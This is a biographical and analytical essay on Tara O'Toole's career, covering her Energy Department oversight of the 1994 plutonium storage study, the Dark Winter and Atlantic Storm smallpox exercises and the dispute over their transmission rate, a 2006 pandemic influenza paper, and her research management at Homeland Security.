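# Tara O'Toole: a career in nuclear safety, biodefense and biotechnology policy

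## Medical training and the Energy Department, to 1997

Tara O'Toole is an American physician who has spent most of her career in or close to government, working first on the safety of nuclear weapons plants and later on defenses against disease. Her later posts dealt with *biodefense*, which covers preparation for and response to deliberate attacks with disease, and the tools needed for both. They also dealt with *biosecurity*, the wider effort to prevent and limit harm from dangerous organisms, whether the cause is nature, an accident or an attacker.

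Her main posts:

- **1989–93:** senior analyst, Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), US Congress
- **1993–97:** Assistant Secretary for Environment, Safety and Health, US Department of Energy
- **2001–03:** director, Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies, of which she was an original member
- **2003–09:** chief executive and director, Center for Biosecurity, University of Pittsburgh Medical Center
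- **2009–13:** Under Secretary for Science and Technology, Department of Homeland Security
- **2014–21:** executive vice president of In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in start-ups for US national security agencies; senior fellow there from August 2021

Most of these dates come from three institutional biographies: ORAU's *Tara O'Toole, MD*, from a university consortium; CNAS's *Tara O'Toole*, from the think tank Center for a New American Security; and the Center for Health Security's *Tara O'Toole, MD, MPH*, from the Johns Hopkins center she once directed. Such biographies are good evidence for posts and degrees but weaker evidence for achievements.

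O'Toole took a bachelor's degree at Vassar College, a medical degree at George Washington University and a master's degree in public health at Johns Hopkins. She did a residency in internal medicine at Yale and held a fellowship in occupational and environmental medicine at Johns Hopkins, and she is board-certified in both fields. Early in her career, she worked with the US Public Health Service as an internist in neighborhood clinics on the east side of Baltimore.

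In 1989 she joined OTA, the small agency that then advised Congress on technical questions, and stayed until 1993. The fellowship was the part of her training most relevant to her next job, overseeing the health and safety of roughly 100,000 workers, by ORAU's count. They worked in the Energy Department's laboratories and its nuclear weapons complex, the factories, laboratories and storage sites that made and maintained US nuclear weapons.

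### The 1993 confirmation

President Clinton announced his choice of O'Toole on April 16, 1993, in a brief notice in the Public Papers of the Presidents, *Nomination for Posts at the Departments of Energy and Education* (1993). The Senate took about six months to consider it. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *O'Toole and Hakes Nominations* (1993) records a single hearing for O'Toole and Jay Hakes, the nominee to run the department's statistical agency. The committee reported both names to the full Senate on September 22. GovInfo's *Department of Energy*, an index to that year's Congressional Record, lists floor remarks on Hakes under September 23 but those on O'Toole only under October 7. The Record for October 7 also contains a form listing O'Toole's past employment and the organizations she had belonged to.

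O'Toole's nomination drew opposition because of her disclosed membership in a study group called the Northeast Feminist Scholars, formerly Marxist-Feminist Group 1. The Washington Times (2009) reported that Republicans attacked the affiliation and that Senator Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming placed her on "America's radical left fringe." The FBI carried out a full investigation before the Senate confirmed her.

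O'Toole gave a detailed reply sixteen years later, when Senator Susan Collins raised the matter at her next confirmation hearing. She said the members were academics, many of them economists, who met for three weekends a year to discuss such things as aging parents, math phobia among women, books and international events. She also said that the group did no political advocacy and that its name was left over from the 1960s and 1970s. The charge concerned her association with the group and had no bearing on her ability to assess plutonium vaults or workplace hazards.

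The biographies disagree about when O'Toole held the Energy Department post. ORAU and CNAS give 1993–97, and the Center for Health Security gives 1994–98. The Senate debated her nomination on October 7, 1993. On October 25, Conway (1993), chairman of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that oversees safety at the weapons sites, sent a copy of a letter to "Dr. Tara O'Toole, EH-1," the code for the head of her office. She had therefore started by late October 1993, and the 1994 date is wrong. There is no similar document for the end of her term, and the ORAU and CNAS biographies share enough wording that they may not be independent sources. But since the Center for Health Security's start date is a year late, its end date probably is too, so 1997 is the better guess.

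### What the office could order

The job carried less authority than its title suggests, because private contractors ran the sites and other assistant secretaries headed the weapons and cleanup programs. The contractor EG&G, for example, ran Rocky Flats in Colorado, formerly the department's largest plutonium processing plant.

Energy Department safety rules passed through several offices before contractors carried them out. Headquarters issued orders, but its main order on packaging and storing plutonium was so general that each site wrote its own detailed requirements. When headquarters adopted a new technical standard, each field office normally sent back a plan for dealing with it. The contractor then did the work, and the department's local office reviewed whether a building was ready for it.

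The safety board's letters roughly show where O'Toole stood in this chain. Conway addressed the October 1993 letter, about plutonium in plastic bags at Rocky Flats, to Thomas Grumbly, the assistant secretary for environmental restoration and waste, for "consideration and action," with a copy to O'Toole. In June 1994 the board sent a plutonium report directly to O'Toole, but only for her "consideration," with copies to Grumbly and the head of weapons programs. The wording of two cover letters is limited evidence, but it fits the other evidence about her role. O'Toole could investigate a hazard and press others to deal with it, but getting a drum opened and repacked depended on Grumbly's side of the department, the field office and the contractor.

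### The 1994 plutonium study

The best documented work from these years shows both the use and the limits of that position. In March 1994 Hazel O'Leary, the Secretary of Energy, ordered a vulnerability study of the department's plutonium, a survey of sites that lists and ranks the ways the stored material could harm workers, the public or the environment. According to *Vol I*, the department's summary of the results, O'Leary acted because stored packages had recently ruptured and the department held large amounts of plutonium in aging buildings.

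The packages were failing because nobody had meant them to last. While Rocky Flats was making weapon parts, plutonium seldom stayed in storage for long. Workers put scrap in drums expecting that someone would later extract the plutonium and discard the rest, so no standard existed for keeping scrap indefinitely. In 1989, all plutonium processing at the plant stopped suddenly. Hurt, De La Paz and colleagues (1994) reported in *Plutonium Storage Safety at Major Department of Energy Facilities*, which the safety board sent to O'Toole, that most liquids stayed in whatever tanks and bottles they were in when processing stopped, and some solids went into haphazard packaging.

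Short-term packaging becomes dangerous through ordinary chemistry. Take a piece of plutonium metal in direct contact with a plastic bag, which is acceptable for a few weeks or months at most:

1. Radiation from the metal breaks down the plastic, which weakens the bag and gives off hydrogen.
2. The hydrogen reacts with the metal to form plutonium hydride, a compound that can catch fire in air.
3. While the container still holds free oxygen, the hydride turns to oxide. Once the oxygen runs out, hydride accumulates.
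4. The weakened bag breaks, most likely when someone handles it. Air rushes in and the hydride burns, possibly with sparks and flame.

Plutonium oxide poses a different problem because it holds on to water, which radiation splits into gas. Hurt and colleagues cited worst-case calculations from Los Alamos for 4.5 kilograms of oxide sealed in a can for 50 years. With 20 milligrams of water per gram of oxide, the pressure could reach 2,550 pounds per square inch, over 170 times that of the atmosphere. With 1 milligram per gram, it would stay below 85 pounds per square inch. How much water remains depends on whether the oxide was heated properly before the can was sealed, and much of the department's stock had not been.

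The board's staff also worried about the liquids. Rocky Flats had about 11,000 liters of plutonium solution in tanks and bottles, plus an estimated 9,000 liters of contaminated liquid in pipes and tank bottoms. Nobody had sampled the tanks since 1989, or inspected the rings inside some of them that guard against an accidental chain reaction. In July 1993 an overhead pipe burst and sprayed contaminated liquid six or seven meters in every direction, but no one was hurt.

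O'Toole's office did not discover these problems. The safety board's staff had been asking about storage at Rocky Flats since early 1992. In May 1993 the plant reported that about 1,800 items had missed their required inspections. The contractor estimated that up to half of these were in plastic, cautiously counting any doubtful item. EG&G maintained that the solutions posed no imminent hazard. After a visit in July, the board's staff were also only moderately concerned about the solutions, which they thought posed more risk to workers than to the public. They became more alarmed because of a report on the scrap drums by William Connor, a senior plutonium scientist at Rocky Flats. In the papers that Conway forwarded that October, the staff cited Connor's findings and concluded that several kinds of scrap were an immediate safety issue. By the following April, Hurt and colleagues were calling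 the department's plans for Rocky Flats "greatly inadequate."

They also found that all four of the largest plutonium sites they reviewed had the equipment and trained people to stabilize most of their plutonium, but only Los Alamos was doing much of it. The reasons for the delay at the other three were a lack of money, unfinished environmental and safety paperwork, trouble disposing of waste, uncertainty about what the department wanted to do with surplus plutonium, and local opposition to restarting the plants. There was also a general belief that the work was not urgent. At Rocky Flats it had been hard even to convince everyone involved that the plutonium was hazardous where it sat.

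If that was the situation, ordering a department-wide survey was sensible, because a ranked list that the sites, headquarters and outsiders had all helped to produce would be harder to dismiss than a watchdog's complaint. But the department already knew in general terms about the danger at Rocky Flats and had done little to correct it, so six more months of study risked becoming a substitute for repacking. This objection is much weaker for the smaller sites, where nobody had made a comparable survey.

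For the survey, teams at the sites reported on their own facilities, while a central Plutonium Working Group designed the method, sent out its own assessment teams and evaluated the results. The working group drew on federal staff, site contractors, consultants and outside groups. State regulators and a representative of public interest groups joined the inspections at Rocky Flats. The Department of Energy surveyed 166 facilities at 35 sites, using well over 80,000 hours of staff time. About 45 outside groups took part in some way, and local news media reported some of the findings before the study was complete.

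The Working Group counted 299 vulnerabilities at 13 sites. The count covered decaying materials and packaging, as well as weaknesses in buildings and procedures. The sites held 26 metric tons of plutonium, not counting the classified quantity inside weapon cores at the Pantex plant in Texas.

The safety board's staff had looked at fewer places and reached blunter conclusions:

| Site | Separated plutonium (metric tons) | Judgment of Hurt and colleagues |
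|---|---|---|
| Rocky Flats, Colorado | 12.9 | Serious, immediate problems with metal, scrap and solutions |
| Hanford, Washington | 3.8 | Mostly stable; exceptions include bottled solutions over 20 years old |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | 2.6 | Adequate for the short term; still processing its own scrap |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 1.8 | Solids acceptable; about 380,000 liters of mostly dilute solution |

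The two exercises agree on where most of the material was, except that the Department of Energy also listed Argonne-West in Idaho, a site outside the board staff's review, among the main holders. The staff's report is more useful for judging urgency because it singles out one plant and explains why. It also warns of a problem that a count of existing hazards could easily miss. The department was postponing or abandoning plans to run its processing lines at Hanford and Savannah River, and Hurt and colleagues feared that both sites would end up in the same condition as Rocky Flats.

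Congress also asked the General Accounting Office, its audit arm, to review the safety of storage at Rocky Flats and the department's efforts to fix it. The office published its review, *Nuclear Materials* (1994), that December.

The study was supposed to make storage safe for the 10 to 20 years or more before final disposal could begin. The Rocky Flats volume of the Department of Energy's *Plutonium working group report on environmental, safety and health vulnerabilities* (1994) describes the results as an information base for choosing interim corrective actions. The study was only partly responsible for any repacking that went ahead, because specialists from the department's major sites had separately drafted a standard by April 1994, months before the Working Group finished. Under that standard, metal and oxide would be stored dry in sealed steel containers, without any plastic, for at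 least 50 years. Los Alamos planned to repack all its metal and oxide along these lines by the end of 1995, but the department had not yet decided how quickly the other sites would have to follow.

O'Leary ordered the plutonium study, and O'Toole's office produced and published it. CNAS credits O'Toole with overseeing several such studies, on toxic chemicals as well as nuclear materials. The format was already in use when she arrived. A similar working group on spent reactor fuel published its report within weeks, in November 1993, so it must have done most of its work before she came. ORAU credits her with developing the first overall management and safety plan for the uranium, plutonium, spent fuel and waste left when weapons production stopped. The plutonium study does not support a claim that large, because its stated purpose was to find hazards and rank them. A plan would also have had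 to set out who repacked what, by when and with whose money.

### Radiation experiments, safety standards and Russia

The evidence for three other pieces of her work from these years comes almost entirely from the biographies. The largest was the inquiry into experiments that exposed people to radiation during the Cold War. ORAU says O'Toole ran the multiagency task force, with a budget in the millions of dollars, that oversaw the government's investigations. The Center for Health Security calls her the government lead of a comprehensive study. Both describe her as managing the effort, but neither credits her with particular findings about the experiments.

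According to her CNAS biography, O'Toole "instituted" a more efficient and effective approach to health and safety standards, while her Center for Health Security biography says she "worked to establish" one. The second version is safer to believe, since much of the detail was still left to individual sites in 1994. A better approach was needed. Hurt and colleagues blamed the lack of detailed department-wide guidance for differences in plutonium storage practices between sites.

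O'Toole also led the US delegation to Russia that set up joint research on pollution around the former Soviet weapons sites, and on the radiation exposure and health risks that came with it.

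## The biodefense centers at Johns Hopkins and Pittsburgh, 1998–2009

In 1998 D. A. Henderson, the physician who had led the worldwide eradication of smallpox, founded the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies in Baltimore. (Some documents call it the Center for Civilian Biodefense Studies.) O'Toole was on the founding team with the physician Thomas Inglesby and Monica Schoch-Spana. She became director in 2001, when Henderson left to run a new federal office for public health preparedness.

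Her profile at the Center for Health Security overstates her role by crediting her with founding the Hopkins center. O'Toole herself said only that she had "helped found and led" two think tanks, at a June 2009 hearing whose record was published as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Nominations of Hon. Tara J. O'Toole and Jeffrey D. Zients* (2011). At the same hearing, Joseph Lieberman said she had managed the Hopkins center from 1999, while Susan Collins said she had directed it from 2001. ORAU's account agrees with Collins's.

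In 2003 O'Toole founded the Center for Biosecurity of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC). It was not an entirely new organization, because the Hopkins staff moved to it together and stayed in Baltimore. O'Toole left in 2009. The center became the UPMC Center for Health Security in 2013 and returned to Johns Hopkins in 2017 as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, its present name. Its later exercises, such as the 2019 coronavirus simulation Event 201, were not her work.

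### The 1999 smallpox scenario

The centers were best known for scenarios that described invented attacks day by day. In a normal year nobody has to decide whether a hospital may lock its doors or which state gets the vaccine first. In a scenario, a particular official has to make each of these decisions on a particular date, which makes it obvious when the official lacks the legal power, information or supplies to act.

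In *Smallpox* (1999), O'Toole imagined an attack on "Northeast," a city of 2.5 million. Terrorists release the virus on April 1, during the vice-president's visit to a university. The FBI has had a hint of a threat but considers it too vague and too sensitive to pass on to health officials. Eleven days after the release, the first patients arrive at an emergency room with fever, and doctors send them home. Two specialists first raise the possibility of smallpox on April 15, when they run into each other in an elevator.

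After that the gaps appear quickly:

- **Legal powers.** The hospital does not know whether it may vaccinate patients' relatives who are not in the building. Police hold visitors inside without being able to tell them why.
- **Vaccine.** Governors want statewide campaigns, while federal officials want to save doses for people who have met a patient. When Washington finally releases 90 percent of its stock, the doses cover 15 percent of the population of the affected states. New production will take two years.
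- **Money.** Hospitals say they cannot afford to isolate everyone with a fever and a rash, and want the government to pay.
- **Public information.** Television commentators misunderstand an expert and report Ebola. Nurses and doctors walk off the job.

By mid-June the United States has 15,000 cases, and by the end of the year smallpox is again endemic in 14 countries.

O'Toole wrote the scenario to start discussion, not to forecast an outbreak. About 50 people fall ill in the first round, more than 700 have fallen ill by May 1, and reported cases reach about 7,000 in the second half of May. Critics would attack the same assumption of roughly tenfold growth per generation in her next scenario. O'Toole also conceded at the outset that smallpox virus was very hard to get, and that only terrorists with a rogue state's resources could obtain and use it. Inglesby wrote a companion piece about anthrax,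 also set in a city called Northeast, in which terrorists spray spores from a truck passing a football stadium, according to Columbia Magazine's *Thinking the Unthinkable*.

### Dark Winter, June 2001

Dark Winter turned the idea into a tabletop exercise, in which participants played decision-makers responding to an unfolding scenario. According to the Center for Health Security, four organizations hosted it on June 22–23, 2001: the Hopkins center, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the ANSER Institute for Homeland Security, and a terrorism-prevention institute in Oklahoma City, which also paid for it. O'Toole, John Hamre and Randall Larsen led the work for the first three, according to testimony by former Senator Sam Nunn published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

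Nunn played the President, and the other players, many of them former senior officials, acted as the National Security Council. They met in an amphitheater at Andrews Air Force Base. *Dark Winter* (2001), the script by the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, divides the exercise into three segments. Each opened with briefings from exercise staff, and the players also got memos, newspaper summaries and video news clips.

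In a summary of *Dark Winter* by The Vindicator, an Ohio newspaper, the story begins on December 9, 2002. Doctors have confirmed 24 cases of smallpox in Oklahoma City, and there are a few more in two other states. The council does not know how the disease spread but assumes an attack. The President orders faster vaccine production, and health workers vaccinate people who had contact with the first victims.

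The vaccine supply limited all of the players' later choices. By most accounts, they had about 12 million doses, enough for less than 5 percent of Americans. They could keep the doses for known contacts and risk missing some, or distribute them more widely and run out. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* (2002) describes how the players "watched helplessly" over the scenario's twelve days as the epidemic reached 16,000 people in 25 states and spread to 15 other countries. Exercise staff also showed them a worst-case projection of more than a million deaths.

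*Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002) lists lessons from the exercise for senior policymakers, including that American hospitals had no room for mass casualties. *Chemical or Biological Terrorist Attacks* (Bennett, 2006), a survey of Mississippi hospitals, describes three groups arriving at hospitals at once in the exercise: people with smallpox, people with ordinary illnesses who feared they had it, and healthy people who were afraid of catching it. Staff had to tell them apart and ration supplies while some of their colleagues stayed away for fear of infecting their families. Nunn told a House hearing a month after the exercise that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency."

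The exercise got far more attention after September 11. Pitt Med, the magazine of Pittsburgh's medical school, reported that Vice President Dick Cheney watched the tapes and asked for a briefing. The government then committed to stockpiling a dose of smallpox vaccine for every American, and Congress provided $3 billion for preparedness. Dark Winter's effect on these decisions is unclear. The center had been asking for a stockpile of 40 million doses before the exercise, and the anthrax letters of autumn 2001 would have pushed any government toward buying vaccine. The exercise probably had the most influence on the choice of smallpox as the disease to prepare for.

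### Atlantic Storm, January 2005

The United States had its smallpox vaccine by the time of the center's next big exercise, Atlantic Storm, so the center used it to explore what would happen to countries that did not. On January 14, 2005, senior political figures from Europe, Canada and the United States played national leaders during another smallpox attack. Madeleine Albright, the former US Secretary of State, and Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former head of the World Health Organization, took part.

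Some of the countries represented had enough vaccine for their whole populations, and others had very little. A leader with a full stockpile had to decide whether to send doses abroad, which might stop the epidemic before it arrived but might also leave voters unprotected if attackers struck there next. No international rule said who should share or how much. This problem differed from the one in Dark Winter because a country could not solve it by buying more vaccine for itself.

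### The disputed transmission rate

In May 2009, when O'Toole was being considered for a post at the Department of Homeland Security, the Fox News report *New Homeland Security Science Chief Nominee Sparks Debate on Bioterror Threat* (Clark, 2009) quoted three of her critics. The most specific, Milton Leitenberg of the University of Maryland, said Dark Winter had tripled the normal transmission rate of smallpox, which made the outbreak almost impossible to contain and guaranteed a disaster whatever the players did. He also called Atlantic Storm, with its dry-powder smallpox, "science fiction."

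The secondary transmission rate, the number at issue, is the average number of people infected by each case in the previous generation. Dark Winter used a rate of 10. The table starts from 3,000 initial cases, the figure most accounts of the exercise give, and leaves out any effect of vaccine or isolation.

| Secondary transmission rate | Initial cases | Next generation | Generation after that | Total |
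|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 333,000 |
| 10, then 5 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 150,000 | 183,000 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 39,000 |

One more generation brings the total to about 3.3 million cases if each patient infects 10 others, or 120,000 if each infects 3. If 30 percent of patients die, as in the 1999 scenario, that means about a million deaths at the higher rate and 36,000 at the lower. The worst case shown to the players therefore depended on the rate of 10. So did the figure of 16,000 cases, because twelve days is too short for more than two generations of smallpox, which would produce only 12,000 cases at a rate of 3.

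O'Toole answered the criticism in June 2009 before the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. She said there was really only "one critic, very persistent," although Fox News had found three. She explained that her team had based the rate of 10 on occasions in the 1960s when travelers brought smallpox into Europe. They excluded cases in which the disease spread no further, because doctors of that era knew smallpox and isolated patients quickly. They also kept only winter cases, since the virus survives best in cool, dry air and a clever attacker would choose that season. The remaining six outbreaks gave a rate between 9.3 and 17.3 at 95 percent confidence, so she called 10 "very reasonable and conservative."

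The winter restriction is fair for an exercise set in December. (O'Toole told the senators that it was set in June 2001, which was when the players met.) The other restriction is harder to defend. Few American doctors in 2001 had ever seen smallpox, so outbreaks that experienced doctors had stopped were a poor guide, but some of the excluded travelers probably infected nobody because they met few people while contagious. Leaving them out raises the average. If six outbreaks averaged 13 further cases and six other travelers infected no one, the average for all twelve would be 6.5.

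O'Toole also told the committee that a 2001 article in *Nature* had put the rate at "somewhere between 4 to 12." This fits an article by Raymond Gani and Steve Leach of Britain's Centre for Applied Microbiology and Research, though some references wrongly cite a study of monkeypox in monkeys. Gani and Leach's article came out on December 13, 2001, almost six months after Dark Winter, so it could support the choice of 10 only in hindsight.

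It only partly supports that choice. CIDRAP News' *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12* (2001) reported that Gani and Leach expected a rate of 4 to 6 in the community, which might temporarily rise to 10 or 12 until doctors recognized the disease and hospitals introduced infection control. O'Toole's "4 to 12" combined these two estimates. Gani and Leach also warned that published values of 10 to 20 came from atypical outbreaks with unusually high transmission, a description that fits the six she had selected. On their figures, 10 is reasonable for the first round of infections, when nobody is looking for smallpox, but too high after the President has appeared on television. The middle row of the table shows the effect of switching to 5 at that point.

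Leitenberg's "tripled" has a source in the same literature. In *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* (2001), Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, most of them at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), used a transmission rate of 3 and said historical averages were well below that. Gani and Leach thought estimates of around 2 had overlooked how many people were already immune in past outbreaks. Compared with their own estimate of 4 to 6, Dark Winter roughly doubled the normal rate.

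O'Toole's last defense was that the transmission rate "does not change the scenario in any way." This is wrong about case counts, and Meltzer and colleagues found the rate to be the most important variable in their model. But her argument has some merit if the scenario was meant to show that the country had too little vaccine. In Meltzer and colleagues' main example, 100 people catch smallpox in the attack. A month later, officials start removing a quarter of infectious patients from circulation each day, and vaccination cuts transmission by a third. The outbreak ends after about a year and 4,200 cases. The median in past outbreaks was 2,155 vaccine doses per case, so stopping this one would take about 9 million.

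Dark Winter began with 30 times as many infections. Cases in the model rise in proportion to the number first infected, so the same response would mean around 126,000 cases and, at 2,155 doses per case, some 270 million doses. The dose estimate is rough because one vaccinated person may be a contact of several patients in a large epidemic. Still, 12 million doses would have been far too few even at the rate Leitenberg preferred.

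The size of the attack therefore matters as much as the rate of spread, and the smallpox models do not show whether terrorists could infect 3,000 people at once. Leitenberg thought they could not. In a 2005 study for the Army War College, he had concluded that the threat was insignificant because terrorists lacked the skill to produce or handle such weapons. Larsen, who helped design both exercises, replied that he was not worried about "some guy in a cave" but about a biologist who turned to terrorism. He added that Leitenberg had no security clearance and so could not see much of the evidence; Leitenberg said some of his information came from US intelligence sources. Outsiders cannot settle that argument. O'Toole's 1999 remark about needing a rogue state's help puts her closer to Leitenberg on the difficulty of an attack than their quarrel suggests.

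### Did the exercises lead to too many laboratories?

The other charge was that alarm about bioterrorism had made an attack more likely. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, told Fox News that since 2001 the government had authorized more than 400 institutions and 15,000 people to handle deadly agents. By then the FBI had named an Army biodefense researcher as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters, so more people with access could mean more potential attackers. Leitenberg counted nearly $57 billion in federal biodefense spending and thought that much of it should have gone to preparing for pandemic influenza. Larsen called this a myth, arguing that biodefense money also improves ordinary public health.

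Ebright's worry about access is serious, but its link to O'Toole's exercises is weak. He traced the growth to the response after the anthrax letters, and said she had helped put that response in place. Dark Winter showed shortages of vaccine and hospital space, and neither calls for hundreds of institutions to keep dangerous germs. His criticism applies better to her general advocacy. She told the committee that she made "no apologies" for it and did not think the country had done too much.

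Collins pressed her on laboratory security, quoting a remark from the year before that the idea of preventing an attack by "locking up pathogens in research laboratories is ridiculous." O'Toole called the remark "inartful." She said she favored certification and training for laboratories at the highest level of containment, but said only that a federal register of laboratories at the level below was worth considering. She was concerned that rules could slow legitimate work. She said that during that spring's H1N1 influenza outbreak, Mexico had first sent its samples to Canada because US rules made them so hard to bring in.

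### The 2006 paper on pandemic influenza

In 2006, Inglesby, Nuzzo, O'Toole and Henderson, all of the Pittsburgh center, published *Disease Mitigation Measures in the Control of Pandemic Influenza*. The paper argues largely against drastic measures in a pandemic, which may have surprised people who knew O'Toole only from the smallpox exercises.

| Measure | Their advice |
|---|---|
| Sick people | Isolate at home, or in hospital if critically ill |
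| Quarantine of people exposed but not ill | No basis for recommending it, for groups or individuals |
| Schools | Closing for 10–14 days is reasonable; longer only if malls, churches, restaurants and the like close too |
| Public events | No communitywide cancellation |
| Travel | No border screening; no closing of air or rail hubs |
| Masks | Essential in hospitals; few data to support them elsewhere |

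The case against quarantine starts from the biology of influenza. People can pass on the virus a day or two before they feel ill, some never feel ill, and the next round of patients appears within two to four days. By the time officials have traced a patient's contacts, those contacts may have infected others. Smallpox spreads more slowly and is easier to recognize. In the data that Meltzer and colleagues used, patients were most infectious in the first three days of the rash, so isolating patients and tracing contacts makes sense in O'Toole's smallpox scenarios but much less sense for influenza.

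Inglesby and colleagues also objected to the disruption such measures would cause. Their "overriding principle" was that communities cope best when normal life is disrupted least. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, Toronto asked some 30,000 people to stay home because of fewer than 500 cases, and had to arrange food and other support for them. Closing schools for months would keep parents, including nurses, away from work and cut off meals for many of the 29.5 million children in the national school lunch program. Inglesby and colleagues also distrusted computer models of such measures because nobody knew how people would behave. For example, children sent home from school might meet at the mall.

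This principle brought the paper new attention during the COVID-19 pandemic. The American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank, reprinted the whole text and recommended it as a guide to managing epidemics better. Opponents of lockdowns had good reason to like it, since Henderson was highly respected and the warnings about schools and lost wages applied to any long closure.

The paper is much weaker as evidence about COVID-19. Inglesby and colleagues reported that good studies did not exist for most measures, but they did not find that those measures fail. They called the idea of slowing a pandemic to make it more bearable "speculative," but did not claim to have disproved it. They were also planning for influenza and assumed an epidemic would last about eight weeks in any one community, with no more than a tenth of its people ill at once, whereas COVID-19 came back in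 waves for years.

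## Running research at the Department of Homeland Security, 2009–2013

In November 2009 O'Toole became Under Secretary for Science and Technology at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Congress had created the department after the September 11 attacks to put border control, airport screening, disaster relief and other functions under one Secretary. The Under Secretary advises the Secretary on research and heads the department's research arm, the Science and Technology (S&T) Directorate.

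The directorate's customers have little in common. Customs and Border Protection wants to find smugglers, the Secret Service wants to protect traveling officials, and firefighters, who do not work for DHS, want lighter air tanks. The directorate cannot make any of them buy what it develops. By law, the Under Secretary also coordinates civilian research against terrorism across the government. In *The DHS S&T Directorate*, a study written for Congress, Shea (2013) pointed out that this coordination depends on the cooperation of people who do not report to her.

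O'Toole took over a directorate with a poor reputation. Joseph Lieberman said at her confirmation hearing that it had had "a difficult launch," and that Congress had cut its $1.4 billion budget by 40 percent for 2007. Her predecessor, Jay Cohen, had tightened its finances and set up teams in which the DHS agencies ranked their needs. But a 2009 review by the National Academy of Public Administration found that the directorate lacked a proper strategic plan.

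### The nomination

President Obama announced O'Toole's nomination on May 6, 2009, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tara O'Toole Nominated for Department of Homeland Security* (2009). On June 10 she gave the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs four priorities: closer ties with the agencies, modestly more money for long-term research, a five-year research strategy, and work to help communities recover from disasters. The committee approved her with one Democrat opposed, and reported the nomination on July 29, according to the Congressional Record Index's *O'Toole, Tara J* (2009). The full Senate did not vote until three months later.

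Senator John McCain delayed the vote on O'Toole's nomination because of her work for the Alliance for Biosecurity, a group of drug and biotechnology companies and her Pittsburgh center. His statement and the Washington Times article it drew on appear in the Congressional Record's *Nomination of Tara Jeanne O'Toole to Be Under Secretary* (2009). The alliance had spent more than $500,000 on lobbying since 2005. O'Toole, its unpaid strategic director, had signed more than a dozen letters to Congress and federal agencies but had not listed the position on her ethics form. One letter asked for over $900 million to develop medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests). Another signer ran a company seeking a federal contract for anthrax vaccine.

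A DHS ethics official said O'Toole did not have to disclose the role because the alliance was not incorporated. O'Toole told McCain that her activities "did not constitute lobbying." The omission seems to have been legal, but senators had good reason to want to know about the role, since she would oversee the government's assessments of biological threats.

McCain said he had sent O'Toole nearly two dozen questions over the previous month and received the last answers that Monday, which explains only part of the delay. More than 200 nominations were stalled at the time, according to *O'Toole and Gallagher confirmed by Senate* (Guinnessy, 2009). Carl Levin opposed her mainly over the smallpox assumptions in Dark Winter. The Senate confirmed her by voice vote on November 4 (*O'Toole Confirmed as DHS Science, Tech Czar*, Security Magazine, 2009).

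### Fewer projects, scored every year

O'Toole explained at a November 2011 hearing, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Science and Technology on a Budget* (2012), that the directorate was spreading its money too thin. Researchers would build a working prototype and then have no money to test it in the field, or find that the agency that had asked for it had moved on to something else or had never planned to buy it.

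Her answer was a yearly review of every project. A panel of outside experts and agency representatives scored each one on six questions:

- Would it make a real difference to the customer's mission?
- Was it likely to reach the field?
- Did it prepare the directorate for future needs?
- Did it match what the customer required?
- Was the customer involved enough?
- Was the approach innovative?

The directorate cut its projects from 283 in 2010 to 158 by November 2011. O'Toole called this a cut of nearly 60 percent, but it was 44 percent. She also said the share of projects rated both high-impact and likely to succeed had "almost doubled," from 38 to 63 percent. The increase was about two-thirds, and dropping weak projects would account for some of it even if none of the remaining projects improved. Still, concentrating the money made sense if partly funded prototypes were making no progress.

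This approach weakened long-term research, and Shea warned that a review favoring likely successes would leave fewer risky projects with large potential benefits. At her confirmation hearing, O'Toole had named DARPA, the Pentagon agency known for such projects, as her model and suggested finding a way to detect the unmanned submersibles that carry drugs to Mexico. By 2013 Shea expected the directorate's own version of DARPA to do mostly conventional work. The directorate published a strategic plan in 2011, but the plan included no funding requirements and no way to measure progress.

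### An Apex project from start to finish

O'Toole created the Apex projects because the directorate had often built things that an officer in the field wanted but that the head of the agency did not consider important. In an Apex project, the agency head names the problem and signs a charter with the Under Secretary, and both sides supply a team.

The first was with the Secret Service, which wanted to improve how it protects officials traveling around the country:

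1. The Secret Service brought the problem to the directorate, and its director and O'Toole approved the goals and the approach.
2. The directorate put together a team from several disciplines, and the Secret Service matched it with a team of its own.
3. The teams mapped the whole protective operation to see where technology would help the people doing the work, and what each improvement would cost.
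4. The Secret Service used the analysis to plan and budget for new equipment.

O'Toole (2012), in *Testimony of the Honorable Tara O'Toole, M.D., MPH*, quoted the Secret Service's director, Mark Sullivan, as saying the directorate had "met every commitment." This is praise from a customer, although O'Toole quoted it to support her budget request. The public evidence covers only the planning, because much of the project was classified. It does not show which devices agents later used or whether they worked.

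A second project, begun in March 2011 with Customs and Border Protection, aimed to create a fast lane for goods moving between Mexico, the United States and Canada. According to O'Toole's profile at the Center for Health Security, the Apex projects also delivered large-scale data analysis to the immigration enforcement and border agencies. But the directorate requested money for an Apex project with immigration enforcement in its fiscal 2014 budget, and O'Toole left in 2013. If the profile is referring to that project, anything delivered during her tenure would have had to come from work done before the request.

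Shea thought that involving senior officials might well get more research into use, but that with larger budgets each failure would cost more. The directorate could run only three or four Apex projects at once, so most of its customers would have to rely on something else.

### Technology foraging and the new divisions

O'Toole wanted every project manager to look for existing technology before developing anything new, a practice she called technology foraging. Ambulance crews, for example, had complained that blood was hard to clean off the boards they use to carry patients. The directorate found that the material builders wrap around houses was cheap, light and waterproof, and had a disposable cover made from it on the market in eight months for $60,000. The directorate also wrote software that let existing weather radars track small boats without identifying equipment.

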